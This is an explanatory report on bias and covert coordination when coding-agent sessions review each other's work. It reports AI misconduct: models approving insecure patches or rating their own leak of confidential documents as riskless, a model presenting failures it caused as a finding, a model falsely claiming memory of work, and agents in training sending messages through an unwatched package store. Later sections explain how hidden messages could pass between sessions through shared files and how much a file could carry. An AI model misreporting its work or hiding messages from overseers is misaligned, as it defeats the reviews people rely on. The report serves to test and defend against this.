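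Coding agents work under long system instructions and often a project's style rules. If B's instructions pushed its code away from the model's usual style, C might treat that code less like its own. Neither study tested this with code, but the possibility is a good reason to run any recognition test under the same instructions the reviewer will have.

### Text placed in the model's own turn

Testers can also look for recognition by prefilling a model's turn with someone else's words and watching what it does next. Wang and colleagues distinguish detection, in which the model says when asked that the text was inserted, from resistance, in which it returns to the answer it would normally have given.

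The researchers needed answers that a model gives reliably but has no strong reason to defend. If the inserted text described something harmful, a model might reject it because of the harm without noticing the insertion. So they wrote 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether mountains are better than beaches, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. This left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice, let the model continue, and asked in a follow-up message whether all of the earlier text was its own.

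When the inserted text was a piece of visible reasoning, Opus had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% with no false alarms. Since it was right about all of the untouched text, it must have caught about 35% of the insertions, because ½(35% + 100%) is about 67.6%. A result of "no false alarms" can sound better than that. The other positions gave a different mix of detection and resistance:

| Where the inserted text was | Opus flagged it | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
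|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all eight models (0.08), so a tester who measured only one would miss much of what the models did.

Even the detections may have had little to do with Opus's own writing. When Opus explained why it thought some reasoning was not its own, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly a visible tag marking the text as reasoning. Opus rarely writes this tag in reply to casual questions, but the researchers had to use it because they couldn't insert text into Opus's real reasoning. For text at the start of an answer, Opus cited the style in 77% of its explanations. These explanations are generated text, so they may not give the real cause.

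Resistance to an inserted answer is no clearer a sign that the model recognized the insertion. In one trial, the inserted turn contained a preference for an open-plan office, though Opus normally chooses a private corner. When asked for a final choice, Opus picked the corner but still treated the inserted answer as its own, saying, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

The same thing happened with questions about ethics and AI behaviour. Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it usually attributed the problem to the question or its own earlier thinking. A model can therefore reject text for its content without detecting that someone else wrote it.

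The wording of the follow-up question also mattered a lot. The standard version explained that someone might have inserted text, and it asked for an immediate answer. When Opus could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on one set of items rose from 72% to 96%. Accuracy fell when the question asked only whether Opus had written every word.

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, with some of the assistant's turns replaced. When asked to judge which turns were original, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the replaced turn as more suspicious in about 80% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned a replaced turn, and they rarely did.

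### Coding transcripts

The coding part of the study is closer to the invoice project. Six models worked on 50 software tasks from SWE-bench, using tools to read files and run tests. Wang and colleagues then loaded the finished transcripts back into the models' contexts as if each model had done the work, and asked in four ways whether it had. The figures below are balanced accuracy, and those for the Claude models exclude transcripts by other Claude models.

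| Wording of the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the messages are its own or inserted | 80% | 54% | 71% | 41% | 57% |
| Doesn't mention insertion | 54% | 53% | 77% | 42% | 55% |
| Mentions insertion and asks for reasoning first | 52% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Explains how insertion works | 77% | 86% | 67% | 58% | 46% |

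With the wording in the first row, Opus 4.5 seems able to recognise its own work and Opus 4.6 doesn't. If the tester asks for reasoning first, Opus 4.6 seems able to and Opus 4.5 doesn't. GPT-5.2 did poorly on these transcripts but reached 74% on ordinary chats, where Opus 4.5 was close to chance.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the fix had worked. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had repaired a bug and the test had passed. Gemini claimed the work and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." It had no such memory, and a tester who used only successful transcripts might have mistaken its confidence for recognition.

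Another problem was that the evaluation software could attach a hidden tag containing a message identifier when it reloaded messages by GPT-5.2. The tag was missing from the transcript the researchers viewed, but it was in the text sent to the model. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the tag as its reason for saying the messages were not its own.

Keeping the tags made a difference of 24 percentage points in how often Opus attributed ordinary chats to itself or to others. On the SWE-bench transcripts, the difference was about 8 points in the opposite direction, but there were only 47 transcripts, so it could easily be chance. Anyone running a test like this should read the exact request that reached the model, because the log viewer may omit part of it.

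### Words the model did not intend

A model may be able to recognize something it has just written by more than its style, since it can compare the words with what it was about to say. Lindsey (2026) tested this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

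Lindsey then repeated the test but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted reply. This time the model often said it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply. So the model was at least partly checking the reply against its own earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

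Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a pattern added to its activations only about 20% of the time, although it never reported one when none had been added.

G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama. They first got Llama to report, correctly, that the opening of its answer to an open-ended question had been prefilled. Then they replaced its stored activations for that question with those for a question that would naturally have led to the opening. In four of five topics, the probability that Llama reported a prefill fell below 1%. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so Llama was making the comparison when asked, not while writing.

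Transferring only the part of the activations that tracked entropy and surprise did not change Llama's report. Yet G. found that editing activations related to entropy could make Llama claim or deny writing nearly every summary, whoever had written it. A model may therefore use different processes to answer "Did you write this?" and "Did someone insert this?", and a good score on one question is weak evidence about the other.

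A model can compare text with an earlier intention only if it has the request that led to the text. B still has that request if it reviews its change before closing the session. C doesn't, so anything it recognises has to come from the code itself.

### Training a model to recognise its own text

A model can also get better at recognizing its own outputs after a tester has concluded that it can't. St. Amand and colleagues trained three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, on examples labelled as their own or another model's. They trained each model on one type of question at a time and tested it on the others.

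Models trained on pairs generally improved on single items too, and training with text in a user message generally helped with text in the assistant's turn. Training on one kind of writing also tended to help with other kinds. Code benefited least, and some models' scores on it fell.

The training changed how the models ranked answers by quality, as well as their answers about authorship. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS ranked its original version's answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before among answers from many models, and Qwen ranked its original version's answers 0.45 places higher. Other kinds of training had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama ranked its original version's answers lower after training in five of seven versions of the experiment.

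The researchers also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's writing as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. The models had apparently learned to associate "mine" with a particular style, which didn't have to be their own. This could also explain why an untrained model can tell two styles apart and still claim the wrong one.

All three models were small, but a developer could still accidentally strengthen recognition while training a model on related tasks. A company should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model it uses for reviews.

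### What an outside team can measure

Which of these tests a company can run depends on its access to the model. Many commercial models are available only through an API, which returns text and perhaps a few probabilities. With an open-weight model, the company can run all of the tests itself.

| Measurement | What the tester needs | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no and pairwise questions | Ordinary access | Yes |
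| Detection and resistance with a complete earlier turn | An API that lets the developer write assistant messages | Often |
| Detection and resistance with a half-finished turn | An API that continues the text from where it stops | Sometimes |
| Entropy on a supplied text | The full set of next-token probabilities at every position | Not usually |
| Recognition after training | A way to train the model | Only if the vendor offers it |
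| Reading or editing activations | The model's weights and software to run them | Only by the vendor |

Wang and colleagues checked 75 combinations of model and provider and found that only 23 reliably continued a half-finished turn. A tester can measure entropy without activations, but needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies rather than for text that the model generates in reply.

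A company that reviews code with an open-weight model could adapt the entropy test as follows:

1. Have the review model and a similar-sized model from another family write functions for the same tasks, and remove any names or leftover formatting.
2. Put each function in the context as the contents of a file, under the instructions that the reviewer normally has.
3. Run both models over both sets of functions and average the entropy over the code alone.
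4. Check whether each model has lower entropy on its own set. If both have lower entropy on the same set, that code is probably just easier to predict.
5. Repeat the comparison without comments and docstrings, since these may account for much of the gap.
6. Include some widely copied code that neither model wrote, to see how low the entropy gets through familiarity alone.

With a closed model, the company can still vary who wrote the code and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The other author's code has to be equally correct and similarly documented, or the model may be responding to a difference in quality.

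## Having a model review work it wrote

If episode C approves B's change, the change may be correct, but C might also favour the code because it resembles what C's own model would write. If B reviews the change itself before closing its session, it may also rate the code more highly because the conversation presents the code as B's own work.

A high approval rate looks the same in all three cases, so each needs its own comparison:

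| Effect | What the tester compares | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | The reviewer's verdicts and the results of tests it can't see | It approves code that passes and rejects code that fails |
| Self-preference | Choices between the model's text and another author's, made by the model and by other judges | The model picks its own text more often than the other judges do |
| Self-attribution bias | Ratings of one unchanged text, shown once as outside material and once as the model's own earlier turn | The rating is more favourable in the model's own turn |

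Scores alone can't separate these effects. In the early work by Panickssery and colleagues, if GPT-4 gave another model's summary 2 points and its own summary of the same article 3, the other summary's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. A score below 0.5 meant that GPT-4 had rated its own summary higher, whether or not that summary was better.

### One patch, rated in different places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided that problem by keeping the text the same and changing only how it reached the model. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main coding test, a model received a real bug report with the relevant files and wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness, in three arrangements:

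- In a new conversation, a user message contained the patch and asked for a rating.
- The patch appeared as the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
- A single request asked the model to write the patch and rate it in the same turn.

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

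For example, suppose three passing patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two failing patches get 5 and 3. All six pairs of a passing and a failing patch are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the model rates more generously and the 5 becomes a 7, that failing patch ranks above the passing patch rated 6. Five of the six pairs are then in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.83. Adding one point to every original rating would leave the AUROC at 1, although more faulty patches might then reach a fixed pass mark.

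These are the results for patches that GPT-5 wrote:

| Reviewer | Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | User message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Its own previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | The same turn as the rating | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Presented as its own previous turn | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order when it rated them in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated each patch in the turn that produced it. Most of the increase in errors came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing ones.

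The effect on approval could be larger. Khullar and colleagues added fake maintainer comments to some files, asking for something insecure, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches that followed these requests, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

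In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just leaked them. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

In new conversations, the stated author hardly affected how a model rated code. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The researchers didn't test whether the obvious remedy of telling the model that somebody else wrote the code would help inside the original conversation, where the model can see that this is false.

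Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the security risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias either.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone testing a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches just as well when they appeared in its own turn, so the position alone didn't cause the problem. In the coding tests, the bias was largest when a model rated a patch that it really had written. A team that tests its reviewer on a stock set of patches by other authors could therefore get excellent results and still have a poor reviewer of the model's own work. (The pattern was less tidy outside coding. Some models also became more lenient about risky computer actions that they hadn't generated.)

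Khullar and colleagues think the models recognise their own answers in some way, but they didn't find the mechanism. Models do badly when asked whether they wrote a piece of code, so the explanation may be less direct. The patch could just look like the natural response to the original request, which is still in the context.

All ten models showed the bias on at least one task, though not on every task. The tasks were short, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for current models at the end of a long coding session, or after the software has replaced most of the conversation with a summary.

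### Choosing between two solutions

Self-preference matters when a reviewer has to choose, for instance between fixes from two agents. To measure it, Barkhordar and Thapa showed models pairs of solutions to short Python exercises, in random order and without names, and asked which was better. The prompt told them to judge correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. Each pair was judged by the two models that wrote the solutions and by a third model that had written neither.

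Call the authors X and Y and the third judge Z. Then:

```text
combined preference = P(X's code chosen | X judges) − P(X's code chosen | Y judges)
X's own share       = P(X's code chosen | X judges) − P(X's code chosen | Z judges)
```

If X's code is better and all three judges can tell, they will all choose it more often, and the differences between their rates will be near zero. The table shows how often each judge chose X's code.

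| X | Y | Z | X judges | Z judges | Y judges | X's own share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% | +11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 45.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.3% | 72.9% | 61.6% | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | +0.4 |

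GPT-5 chose its own code over DeepSeek's 71% of the time, but DeepSeek chose GPT-5's code just as often, so that figure isn't evidence of self-preference. Only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own code, and only against DeepSeek's. Correctness doesn't explain it, because the combined preference was about the same on the 228 pairs where both solutions passed or both failed.

Much of Haiku's preference for its own code seems to be a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini. Haiku also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's, neither of which it had written. It showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also well documented. Its preference for its own code over DeepSeek's disappeared when the researchers rewrote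 both solutions in a uniform style.

The choice of third judge can distort the result. In the comparison of Gemini and DeepSeek, Haiku chose Gemini's documented code more often than Gemini or DeepSeek did. Compared with Haiku, DeepSeek appears to favour its own code by 11.4 points, even though it chose Gemini's solution in most pairs. The combined preference doesn't depend on a third judge, so it is safer to report. A tester who needs to know which model is responsible for the preference should use several third judges.

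Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a much wider spread on general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two separate models scored the answers of 20 models, and the researchers kept pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. Each model judged each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, they then subtracted how often the model chose a preselected answer when neither answer was its own.

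Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Models that were better at recognising good answers were not reliably less biased.

Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove any general preference for a style, but it can't fully do this. If a judge favors long answers and also writes them, it will keep choosing its own. In the baseline, the preselected answer is the longer one only about half the time, so the preference averages out there, and subtracting the baseline doesn't remove it from the result. Some of the 74% could therefore reflect a style preference, like Haiku's preference for docstrings. Only 3 of the 100 requests involved writing code, so the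 figures are also a poor guide to choosing a code reviewer.

St. Amand and colleagues gave three small models recognition training, which also made them more likely to pick their own text as the better of two answers, by a median of 25 percentage points. The researchers didn't check whether the new judgements were less accurate, but the texts hadn't changed, so a shift this large is hard to defend as a judgement of quality.

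### When the reviewer agrees because the work is good

GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 in new conversations shows that a model can judge its own code well. A company that treated every approval as bias would throw away useful reviews and miss the opposite problem, a reviewer that rejects good work.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve current models as reviewers of correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If those rates applied to 100 software changes of which 10 were faulty, the strictest reviewer would raise about 53 false alarms and the most lenient about 2. Engineers who get 53 false alarms will probably start ignoring the reviewer.

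To measure how accurately a model reviews its own work, a team needs changes whose correctness it already knows. It should report two approval rates, one for changes that pass the hidden tests and one for changes that fail. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that approves everything will also approve every correct change. The team should also check the tests, because a wrong test can make a correct verdict look like an error.

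A reviewer with good average accuracy can also fail on the cases that matter most. Feng (2025) reports in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* that stronger models are better judges but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judging suffers more when they are wrong. This is a particular concern for the invoice parser, because if C's model would have guessed the comma rule from the same three invoices, C is unlikely to question that rule in the code.

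*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test on everyday work at Epoch AI, a research group, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures, which its own setting had caused, as a key finding about those models. The example suggests giving a reviewer the settings and raw results as well as the written conclusion, though it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would have caught the same mistake in someone else's experiment.

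### A fresh context for episode C

C already starts in a new session, so it avoids the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias. Skipping C and asking B to check its work before finishing would lose that advantage. It would be convenient, though, because B has already read the files, and it can take little compute because the software can reuse its stored processing of the conversation (the KV cache).

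*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four ways of having a model review its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them in each of the four ways. The paper's main measure, F1, combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error.

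| Type of review | What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished text | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The finished text and the original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

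Review in the new session clearly beat a second review in the old one (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song originally reported a broader advantage, then narrowed the claim after finding that the records of one same-session run might not be raw model output.

Other features of the experiment make the comparison hard to interpret. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, which could have affected both the reviewing and the scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 also planted the errors on purpose, so the results may not apply to mistakes a model makes without noticing. Song cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors from an outside source. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%, though none of the models used reasoning.

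Reviewing work in a new session uses modestly more tokens. Song estimates about 5,000 for the review, compared with 50,000 or more for a typical session that produced the work. A code reviewer that opens related files would need more. The bigger drawback is that the new session has no record of which tests the original session ran or what it tried and rejected.

The company should still give C the engineer's request, because C can't otherwise tell whether a change does what the engineer wanted. Reviews in Song's experiment scored lower with the request than without it, but the difference was not statistically clear (p = 0.057). Test results are worth passing on too. B's account of why its change is correct is less useful, because C may accept the argument instead of checking the code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models that judge code, adds a long note of self-justification to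 one of two solutions while leaving the code unchanged. The company could do a similar test by running C with and without B's description and seeing how often the verdict changes.

### Showing the change as outside material

A new session helps only if C receives B's patch as outside material. The software should put the patch in a user message or let C open it as a file. It should not load B's conversation into C's context, because the patch would then look like C's own earlier output.

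A review command might start a new session, continue the current one or send the work to a subagent, and products don't always make clear which. The engineer should look at the request that reaches the model. If B writes a subagent's instructions, it can still pass on the conclusion that the amount parsing works and only the new function needs checking. A fixed review prompt written by a person avoids this.

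The evidence for this choice is the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 when GPT-5's patch moved from a user message in a new conversation to GPT-5's own earlier turn. That comparison changed both the conversation and the role label, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The company may as well change both, since presenting the patch as outside material takes almost no extra work in a new session.

### Using another model family

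GPT-5 already scored 0.99 when judging its own patches in a new session with the patch in a user message, so a reviewer from another model family has little room to improve on this measure. The case for using a second family is stronger when C has to choose between its own model's solution and somebody else's, because a new session doesn't remove a preference for a familiar style.

A newer version of the same model is a weaker choice of reviewer than a model from another company. *Bias in the Loop* examines shared model family as a possible source of bias, because a judge could favour code from a related model with a similar style. A reviewer from another company will still have its own preferences. Claude Haiku's preference for docstrings affected its choice even when both solutions came from other models.

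A model from another family might also question an assumption that the first model tends to make, but none of these experiments measured this for errors like the comma rule. A second model that sees the same three American invoices may well make the same guess. The drawbacks are more certain, since the company would need another vendor, permission to send it the company's code, and a new round of testing. With false rejection rates as far apart as 2% and 59%, the company can't assume that a replacement reviewer will be as strict as the old one.

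When a choice between two solutions is close, it may help to have the reviewing model judge each criterion separately. Yang and colleagues had biased judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the measured bias by an average of 31.5%. For code, the criteria could be correct results, handling of invalid input, security and effects on existing features. The company would have to test the code version itself, and a failed correctness test should decide the choice regardless of the other criteria.

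### Tests that don't depend on opinion

None of these arrangements gives C the missing German invoice. C could review B's credit-note function in a new session, find that it correctly reuses `parse_amount`, and approve it without any bias, yet still miss the mistake because it never saw the evidence.

As with the parser, the tests for credit notes should use real documents and amounts from accounts. The engineer can prepare them before B starts and keep some hidden from B. A model can write the test code, but the expected amounts have to come from the records. If B or C works them out from the parser, the tests will repeat the comma rule.

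The tests mainly require time from someone who knows the invoices, and the examples need updating when a supplier changes its format. Running the tests takes very little effort. They cover only the cases that somebody collected, so C can help by listing the currencies, number formats and kinds of credit note they leave out, which doesn't rely on its approval. Accounts can then say which of those occur and supply real examples.

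## Judging whether separate sessions could coordinate through shared files

The company relies on C to catch B's mistakes, but B and C may be the same model. If copies of a model could pass information to each other through the project's files without the engineers noticing, C's review would no longer be a separate check. Starting C in a fresh session wouldn't fix that, because C still has to read the files.

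Suspicion of coordination usually starts when two episodes show the same odd behavior. Several explanations are more ordinary than a secret message, and an engineer should rule them out first.

### Four reasons two episodes act alike

| Explanation | In the invoice project | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open hand-off note | A writes the comma rule in the design note, and B follows it | A later episode that opens the note |
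| Copied habit | A's function doesn't check the currency, and B writes a credit-note function that doesn't either | Visible code that later episodes imitate |
| Identical choice | C, given the same three invoices, would have guessed the same comma rule | The same model and similar inputs, but no shared file |
| Hidden message | A's files hold information for B that an engineer reading them would miss | A sender, a carrier that survives, a shared convention and a reader that acts on it |

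Engineers want hand-off notes, even though a note can be wrong. Habits spread through ordinary imitation, as when the agent in the python_unidiff case reused its own faulty line-splitting. B would probably copy a human's code that lacked a currency check just as readily.

Identical choices are the easiest to mistake for coordination, because two copies of a model have the same weights and will often settle an ambiguity the same way. If C accepts the comma rule because it would have made the same guess, the German supplier still gets 1.25 euros, but nothing has passed from A to C.

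Models can misread this kind of agreement too. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI agent that found notes from other agents that had given up on a task. The agent reasoned, "They concur impossible!" and called this "significant evidence". But those agents had been reading each other's notes, and if they ran on the same model, they probably shared its blind spots.

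To separate the explanations, an engineer can change what B reads and run it several times in each condition:

1. Remove A's files and give B a short specification. If B makes the same choice anyway, the model's own tendencies are enough to explain it.
2. Put the files back, but change the visible rule or pattern. If B follows the change, it was relying on an open note or copying a habit.
3. Replace A's files with another author's version that behaves the same way, states the same facts and has the same visible patterns. If B's behaviour changes, something in A's wording or style affected it.

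Salem and colleagues recommend a test much like the last step, in which the tester swaps in another model's text and measures the difference. Finding a difference would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that A sent a message, because terse code from A may lead B to write terse code without either episode communicating anything.

### What a hidden message would need

Having information that B lacks doesn't by itself make A a sender. If A finds that nobody tests credit notes, for example, it could report this in the design note, where an engineer would see it. To send the information secretly, A would have to leave it out of the design note and vary something else in its output instead.

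The signal then has to survive until B reads it. A tool may reformat the parser, and an engineer may shorten the design note. Such changes destroy some signals but not others. C would see `parse_amount` only if it opened the parser, so a message from A could reach B but not C.

B also has to attach the same meaning to the signal as A did. Someone could supply that convention through a system prompt, an instruction file or training. Otherwise A and B would have to arrive at it independently. Being the same model would help, since copies often answer the same question alike, but A and B have different contexts, and B would first have to realise there was something to look for. If the company upgraded its model between the two episodes, a convention peculiar to the old model might stop working.

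Finally, B has to act on what it reads. If C would have approved a change anyway, a hidden request for approval makes no difference. The engineer can therefore give C changes with known defects, some written by C's own model and some by others, and check whether C approves its own model's changes more often. A higher rate could also come from self-preference or a shared blind spot, so the engineer would still have to run the file-swapping test.

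Hidden coordination doesn't require self-recognition, because a reader that knows the convention can respond to a signal regardless of who wrote it. In much of the testing by Salem and colleagues, the researchers put the stored information into the input themselves, and the models used it even though they hadn't written it. Recognition might help a reader decide when to look for a message or whether to trust one, but a model's results on authorship tests don't establish whether it will take part in hidden coordination.

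### Implicit memory

Salem and colleagues use the term "implicit memory" for a model carrying information from one session to a later, separate one when nobody has set up storage for that purpose. The model puts information into its ordinary output and recovers it when that output comes back as input. Because the shared files act as the memory, this can still happen when a product's memory feature is turned off.

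They argue that a model can reliably add to such a memory but can't delete from it. Suppose B finds no signal in a copy of the parser. A later episode may have removed it, or B may have a copy from before anyone added it. B can't tell which, so a missing signal can't reliably mean "cancelled". A count kept this way would give only a minimum, because some episodes may have worked from outdated copies.

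That limit is weaker in a software project than in a chat or an email. B normally gets the current version of the parser, and if it can read the Git history, it can put the versions in order. A defender shouldn't assume that old information can't be retracted.

Implicit memory can be induced, meaning someone deliberately sets it up, or organic, meaning it arises on its own. Salem and colleagues induced it by instructing or training models to carry information from one session to another. A third party that writes a commercial product's system prompt could do the same, as could someone who tampers with training data or releases an altered open-weight model. The invoice company can guard against this by finding out who wrote the system prompt and where the model came from.

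Salem and colleagues say they do not claim that the organic form occurs in today's models. They think it could develop where a model repeatedly revises its own work, since carrying information forward would help the model stay consistent and avoid repeating earlier reasoning. To test this, they propose training simplified models on tasks that reward passing information between sessions and checking whether a hidden channel appears.

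Coding agents need a hidden channel less than this argument implies. An agent that can write a progress file already has an easier and more reliable way to help the next session. A hidden channel would be useful mainly if the agent had no permitted place to write or had something to conceal.

The models' ability may also limit coordination. Salem and colleagues cite work by Zolkowski and colleagues in which leading models could not reliably hide short messages under standard conditions, but could when given a scratchpad or a scheme to follow. Models have improved since, so that finding may no longer hold.

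### How much a file could carry

A defender can put a ceiling on the amount of hidden information without knowing how anyone would hide it. The calculation starts from free choices, which are points where several options would serve the task equally well, such as what to call a local variable. Choosing one of k options can distinguish k possibilities, or log2(k) bits. With n independent choices there are kⁿ combinations, which gives:

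```text
capacity ≤ n × log2(k) bits
```

If A's parser contains 40 such choices with four equivalent options each, it can carry at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, or ten characters of plain text at eight bits per character. When the number of options varies, the maximum is the sum of log2(k) over all the choices, where k is the number of options for each choice.

The real figure would usually be lower. Choices in code depend on one another, because a project's style settles many of them at once. To avoid notice, a sender would also have to pick each option as often as it usually does. If a model normally picks one of the four options 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits per choice, so forty choices would carry only about 10 bits on average.

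A file's capacity to carry a message between sessions isn't evidence that they used it that way. Code written by a programmer who has never used a language model has the same 80 bits of capacity if it contains the same free choices. A small capacity isn't very reassuring either, since one bit is enough to tell C to approve a change.

To show that a channel is in use, an engineer needs evidence that A's free choices depend on something A knew but did not state, and that B's behaviour depends on those choices. The engineer can look for both by running A 100 times on the same task and telling it in half the runs that a person will check every change by hand. After discarding runs that mention this openly, the engineer checks whether a classifier can tell the two sets of files apart. The engineer then has B work from files in each set, with identical instructions, and compares how carefully B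 tests its own changes.

A classifier might well succeed, because almost anything in a model's context can affect how it writes. Its success would show only that the files contain a trace of A's context. If B also behaved differently, the engineer would need to check whether B was responding to a visible difference, such as A having written more tests.

### Why training might favour helping a later episode

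Training that rewards each episode only for its own result can still encourage A to help B, even though A's effort would seem wasted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

In their terms, an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. The learner pursues the incentive if it exhibits the behaviour. Changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same.

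Their test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. But a learner that considers only the current reward should defect every time, and learners trained with the basic method almost always defected.

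The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but many now cooperated, especially in large populations. The selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

This happened even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the correlation between a learner's successive moves was responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its cooperative moves mostly earn 0 and its defections mostly earn −1/2. Cooperation therefore looks better, although switching to defection would gain half a point in any given round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made this mistake without any selection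 step in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

These learners were tiny, so they are a poor basis for predicting a coding agent's behaviour. But a similar selection effect is plausible for coding agents. A developer that compares versions of a model on projects lasting many sessions, and keeps the best, will favour versions whose early sessions help later ones. That is desirable when it produces better design notes, but it could also favour a version that passes on a way to cheat a test.

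Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of each cooperative move. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most of their simple tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender. It also depends on the learners being rivals, so for language models a developer would have to swap files between competing versions. Swapping them between copies of one version would still benefit the same weights.

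Some training directly rewards agents for helping each other. The forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* describes a possible setup in which every agent in a shared workspace receives the sum of all the agents' scores, even if their tasks are unrelated. An agent would then gain by helping with a task nobody had given it. The concern in the post is that such an agent might not learn clearly whose scores matter, and might go on to help agents outside its group.

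### Messages in a place nobody was watching

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar case involving agents in training that the company meant to keep isolated from one another. On 12 May 2026, one of them left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found that they could use the store too, and it became a message board.

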